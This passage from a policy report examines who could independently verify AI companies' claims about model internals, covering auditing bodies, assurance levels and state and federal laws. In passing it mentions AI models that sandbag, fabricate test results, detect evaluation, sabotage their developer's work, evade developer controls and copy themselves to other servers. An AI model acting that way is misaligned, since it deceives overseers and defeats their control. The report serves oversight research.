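| Government institutes | High at the UK institute | Early versions | Fairly high | By agreement |
| Professional auditors | Low | Depends on the contract | Depends on who pays | Usually a standard report |
| Academics and replication groups | High | The public service | High | Free to publish |

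### Checks from inside the company

Of the candidates, only a separate team inside the company could check a finding in the few days between the analysis and the release. The teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game worked blind, and a company could check a real finding the same way by giving a second team the snapshot and the transcript but not the first team's conclusion.

The second team would have the same employer and launch date as the first. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies may press safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early. They consider internal audit departments useful but not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

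Anthropic has also used Claude to compare a draft of the June card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. That kind of review can show that a draft leaves out the researchers' doubts, but not that an NLA readout was wrong. A model that reran the analysis could catch a wrong readout, although it might miss the same things as the model it was checking.

### Rivals

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran behavioural tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other. Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse in OpenAI's models, while OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks and questions it could not answer.

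Both companies have people who could examine a model's internals, and OpenAI has trained SAEs on GPT-4. But neither company is likely to give its activations to a competitor. A rival also has mixed motives, because it gains from finding a fault but may be lenient with a company that will soon be testing the rival's own models.

A rival could help check a finding without seeing any activations. For example, OpenAI could write the sessions for a null test and state in advance what result would count against Anthropic's finding. Anthropic would run the test on its own machines, and both would commit to publishing the outcome. This would prevent Anthropic from choosing a test it expected to pass, though OpenAI would still have to trust Anthropic to run the test honestly.

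### METR and Apollo Research

In the first half of 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. Some people took this for an audit, but METR later said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Readers of release documents can easily make a similar mistake and take a statement that METR tested a model to mean that METR approved it.

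METR's work has since moved closer to auditing. In 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. In such a review, outsiders judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. Readers of a system card would like the same check for each finding about internals, but reading an argument about a model's activations is not the same as analysing the activations. METR also worked mainly from transcripts when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face.

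METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which makes it more independent than a paid contractor. However, it has used free model access and computing credits from them. It still depends on the companies for access, and a company that disliked a report could provide less support for the next evaluation.

Apollo Research has more experience with internals. Its researchers have trained probes to detect deception in an open Llama model. With closed models it has mostly studied behaviour and written reasoning, and its work on Opus 4.6 shows the limits of that approach. According to Anthropic's February card, Apollo Research tested an early version and found that the model often said it was being tested. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic could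 continue by steering the model away from signs of a test, but Apollo Research could not.

### Governments, accountants and academics

The UK AI Security Institute has the most relevant experience of any government body. Its sandbagging game gave auditors practice at finding models that deliberately underperform, including by examining their internals. Brundage and colleagues report that the institute and Anthropic also tested software from the non-profit OpenMined that runs evaluations inside a secure enclave, so that the developer's weights and the evaluator's tests both stay private. So far they have used it only on small systems that are not products.

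Tests by the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Governments can also protect secrets and do not need a company's fees. But they are not fully independent, because a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed or may be one of their customers.

Accounting and security firms know how to sample records, test controls and write reports that outsiders can compare. But they would have to hire interpretability researchers or work with a specialist organisation to check findings about a model's internal mechanisms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could subcontract the technical work while taking responsibility for the whole audit.

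Academics and groups such as Second Look Research are free to publish what they find, and they did most of the work that exposed weak methods in interpretability. They have no access to Anthropic's snapshots, but they could design tests for a verifier who has access.

### Four levels of assurance

Outside checks differ in how much the verifier has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a short test from a thorough investigation. Some of these researchers work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do the auditing, so they stand to benefit from more of it, though they wrote as individuals.

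The levels describe audits of a whole company. The fourth column below applies them to a single mechanism finding.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What an auditor could establish about a mechanism finding | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Whether behaviour fits the finding | $300,000 to $600,000 |
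| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals, test logs, staff interviews | Whether the company ran the analysis as described and chose its examples fairly | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights and activations of all models, training data, internal messages | Whether the finding survives new experiments | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with protection against tampering | Whether the company faked the evidence | Several million dollars a year |

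Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if large investments began soon, and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

For the invented test result, an auditor at AAL-1 could give early versions of the model similar tasks and count how often they invent results, but would have to trust Anthropic's account of what the NLA showed. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat a sample of the company's own tests. If the sample included the NLA analysis, the auditor could see the unpublished readouts and check whether the published ones were typical. Brundage and colleagues list selective reporting of favourable results among the problems AAL-2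 can detect.

Only AAL-3 explicitly includes extensive interpretability research by the auditors. They could run the null test, steer the model and compare the early snapshot with the released one. At AAL-4, they could also rule out that the company had supplied false activations or a different model. That assurance would matter for an international treaty, but a customer deciding whether to trust a paragraph in a system card would rarely need it.

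The levels are an imperfect fit for checking findings about mechanisms because each higher level increases both the depth of access and the breadth of the audit. An auditor who wants to steer one snapshot needs white-box access for perhaps two weeks, but not several years of access to the company's messages. A narrow audit with deep access would be much cheaper than AAL-3 and would check the finding better than AAL-1.

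Brundage and colleagues would probably object that narrow audits mislead people. They describe "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company's overall risk. A company may have many versions of a model in use, some with fewer safeguards than the public one, and a good result for one version is weak evidence about the others. This objection is strong when a narrow audit is used as a safety certificate, but much weaker when the auditor's report is explicitly limited to confirming one claim about one snapshot.

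### The comparison with financial audit

Financial audit is the obvious precedent for checking claims about an AI model's internals, because investors who can't inspect a company's books rely on an auditor who can.

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a rule that payment must not depend on the result, but they consider this rule insufficient because an auditor may hope to be hired again. The collapse of the energy company Enron is the standard warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for the company. An AI evaluator that also sold research or training data to a developer would have the same conflict of interest.

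Other professions also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to meet in AI, because an evaluator whose only clients were six large developers, each paying the same, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher, or that evaluators could take on other clients. At AAL-3, they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

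A company that picks its own verifier can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues report that this has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want standard contracts to make it harder. A regulator could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. US law already uses a levy to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the work of financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI.

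**Liability.** In the United States, investors who buy newly issued shares can sue the accountants who certified false accounts in the offering documents. Applying the same rule to interpretability would be risky because honest experts can disagree about whether an activation shows a belief, and few would sign a report if a later paper contradicting it could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow best practice, as long as injured people still have a remedy. A sensible rule would hold verifiers liable for reporting tests they did not run, but not for reasonable interpretations that later prove wrong.

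The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on evidence. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but nobody outside Anthropic has a second record of Claude's activations. Accountants also apply detailed rules about what counts as income or debt, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough.

A verifier could therefore be more confident in stating that a company ran a particular analysis on a particular snapshot and reported every result than in stating that the model knew a result was invented. The first statement is close to what auditors already certify. The second is a scientific judgement, and a verifier's signature does not make it more certain. The verifier should separate these two kinds of opinion in the published report.

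If a company refuses to give financial auditors important evidence, they qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to go further and draw unfavourable conclusions from an unjustified refusal. A release document could at least record, for example, that the verifier asked for the activations and did not receive them.

### A small pool of specialists

Strict independence rules could leave nobody to do the work. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. They propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If a long waiting period for former employees would exclude too many people, they would let former employees do a specific technical task under a lead auditor with no such ties.

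The shortage of qualified, independent reviewers is worse for findings about internals. Anthropic's researchers know best how the NLA fails on Claude, but those who helped build it have a reputation to protect. A reviewer who has never worked with the tool could miss a bad setting.

Releasing tools publicly can enlarge the pool, because people who learn to use them on open models could later check closed ones.

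Verifiers could also divide the work so that nobody needs every qualification. An academic with no ties to the company could design the null test and write down the prediction, which might take only a few days. The company's engineers could run the test while an outside specialist watches, and a lead auditor could compare the result with the prediction. This arrangement stops the people who made a finding from deciding what would refute it, but it does not protect against deliberate fraud.

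### What the laws in Europe, California and New York require

Governments have begun to require documents about advanced AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can comply. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

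| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed | A public safety framework and a report with each new model | A public safety framework and a report with each new model |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required, but large developers must state how far outsiders took part | None required |
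| Internals | Mentioned as something evaluators may need to see | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU code comes closest to covering findings about internal mechanisms. Companies that sign it must describe a model's capabilities and tendencies, explain why they consider the risks acceptable, and include random samples of inputs and outputs from their tests. They must also give evaluation teams adequate access, which can include activations and gradients where appropriate. But the code does not require a section on internals, so a company could meet the documentation requirements with behavioural tests alone.

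Signatories to the code must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one that has already passed the process, or unless they searched early and found nobody qualified. Because specialists are scarce, a company could use the second exception by truthfully saying that it had found no suitable verifier for a claim about internals. Signatories send their report to the AI Office, not to the public, an arrangement similar to the confidential filing that some developers would prefer.

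The AI Act allows fines for companies that give incorrect or misleading information in response to a request from the European Commission. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The rule does not directly cover a misleading claim in a public system card, though the Commission could ask the company for the evidence behind that claim.

SB 53 covers public statements by developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and they may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety framework.

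In the example of the invented test result, SB 53 would probably not apply even if the sentence "The model internally knew the result was fabricated" were wrong, because the sentence is not about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But if a company wrote "we examined the model's internals and found no sign that it would evade our control", it would be describing how it manages a risk that the law covers.

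Even then, the company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never ran the search would not have this defence, but one that sincerely believed the result of a search with a low detection rate probably would, because researchers have not agreed on how high the rate should be. The law is therefore better suited to punishing lies about what a company did than overconfident interpretations of what it found. General laws against deceptive advertising and misleading investors could apply to some other statements.

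The maximum fine of $1 million is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost. The fine alone would give a large developer little reason to pay for the audit, but the developer might worry more about a public case damaging its reputation.

SB 53 has one rule that would help a verifier. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but they must describe what they removed and why, so readers can at least see that something is missing. Developers must also keep the full version for five years.

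After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the state amended it to follow California's law closely. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could develop the expertise to question a claim about a model's internal mechanisms, although the law does not require it to.

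Illinois has joined them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three states have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that required transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But transparency helps less when readers can't check what a company discloses. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California's officials apply the law will also matter elsewhere.

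### The White House accord

Six companies have agreed to outside checks without a federal law requiring them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor to do the same.

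In January, the companies are also due to adopt standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether they are keeping to the accord. Nobody has fully defined the "key areas" the new controls must monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Faisal adds that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

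The accord could still give outsiders their first regular role inside all six companies. The contracts will determine whether this helps to verify findings about internal mechanisms. A company with four weeks to choose an auditor will probably pick one it already knows. If the contract covers only behaviour and security, the auditor may never get access to the model's activations. A clause allowing the auditor to examine the evidence for any safety claim in a release document would solve this without needing to mention interpretability.

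### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to require outside checks. In March 2026, three representatives introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. It would require companies to be transparent about how they build, train and deploy large models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026). The act is the closest of the federal proposals to a documentation law.

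The Great American AI Act, a broader draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could also override the three state laws on advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan then turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and produce transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

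In September, a coalition of advocacy groups argued in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow and that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which became public in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found certain imminent risks, such as a model evading its developer's controls, would have to report them within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

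This draft would adopt the payment rule that Brundage and colleagues consider necessary but insufficient. The reporting rule also suits evidence from behaviour better than from internals. An evaluator who saw a model copy itself to another server would know what to report, but one who saw NLA readouts about escaping would have to decide within three days whether they showed an imminent risk, a fictional theme or a guess by the describing model.

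Critics objected mainly to another part of the draft, which would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

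By early December, Congress had three main proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
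| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for harm that models cause to third parties through unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act would make the most difference to mechanism findings because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. An evaluator already inside Anthropic could have examined the snapshot behind the invented test result while researchers were still studying it. An auditor who arrives after release needs the company to have kept that snapshot, the transcripts and the NLA that fits it.

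Government evaluators would also avoid the main conflicts of interest in financial auditing, because the company would neither choose nor pay them. But evaluators who work in the company's offices every day can come to share its assumptions, and some may hope for a job there. The government would also need to recruit from the same small pool as the developers, who can pay much more. Rotating evaluators between companies would make them less likely to adopt one company's assumptions, but it would increase the risk of spreading trade secrets.

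The sponsors' outline adds civil penalties, incident reports and more transparency. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". For findings about internals, the most important details of the final text would be whether "testing" includes reading and changing activations, and whether evaluators could publish a disagreement with the developer's system card. The second matters because a report that stayed inside the Commerce Department would not help the card's readers.

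Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Anthropic changed its main tools for examining model internals at least twice in less than nine months.

Congress or a state could enact a smaller requirement sooner. A company that publishes a finding about a model's internals would have to keep the snapshot, full transcripts and trained tool for several years, much as California already makes developers keep unredacted copies of their documents. Storing these files would cost little compared with training the model, and they could stay on the company's own servers. Verifiers could check the finding later, even if nobody with the skill, access and independence was available when the company released the model.
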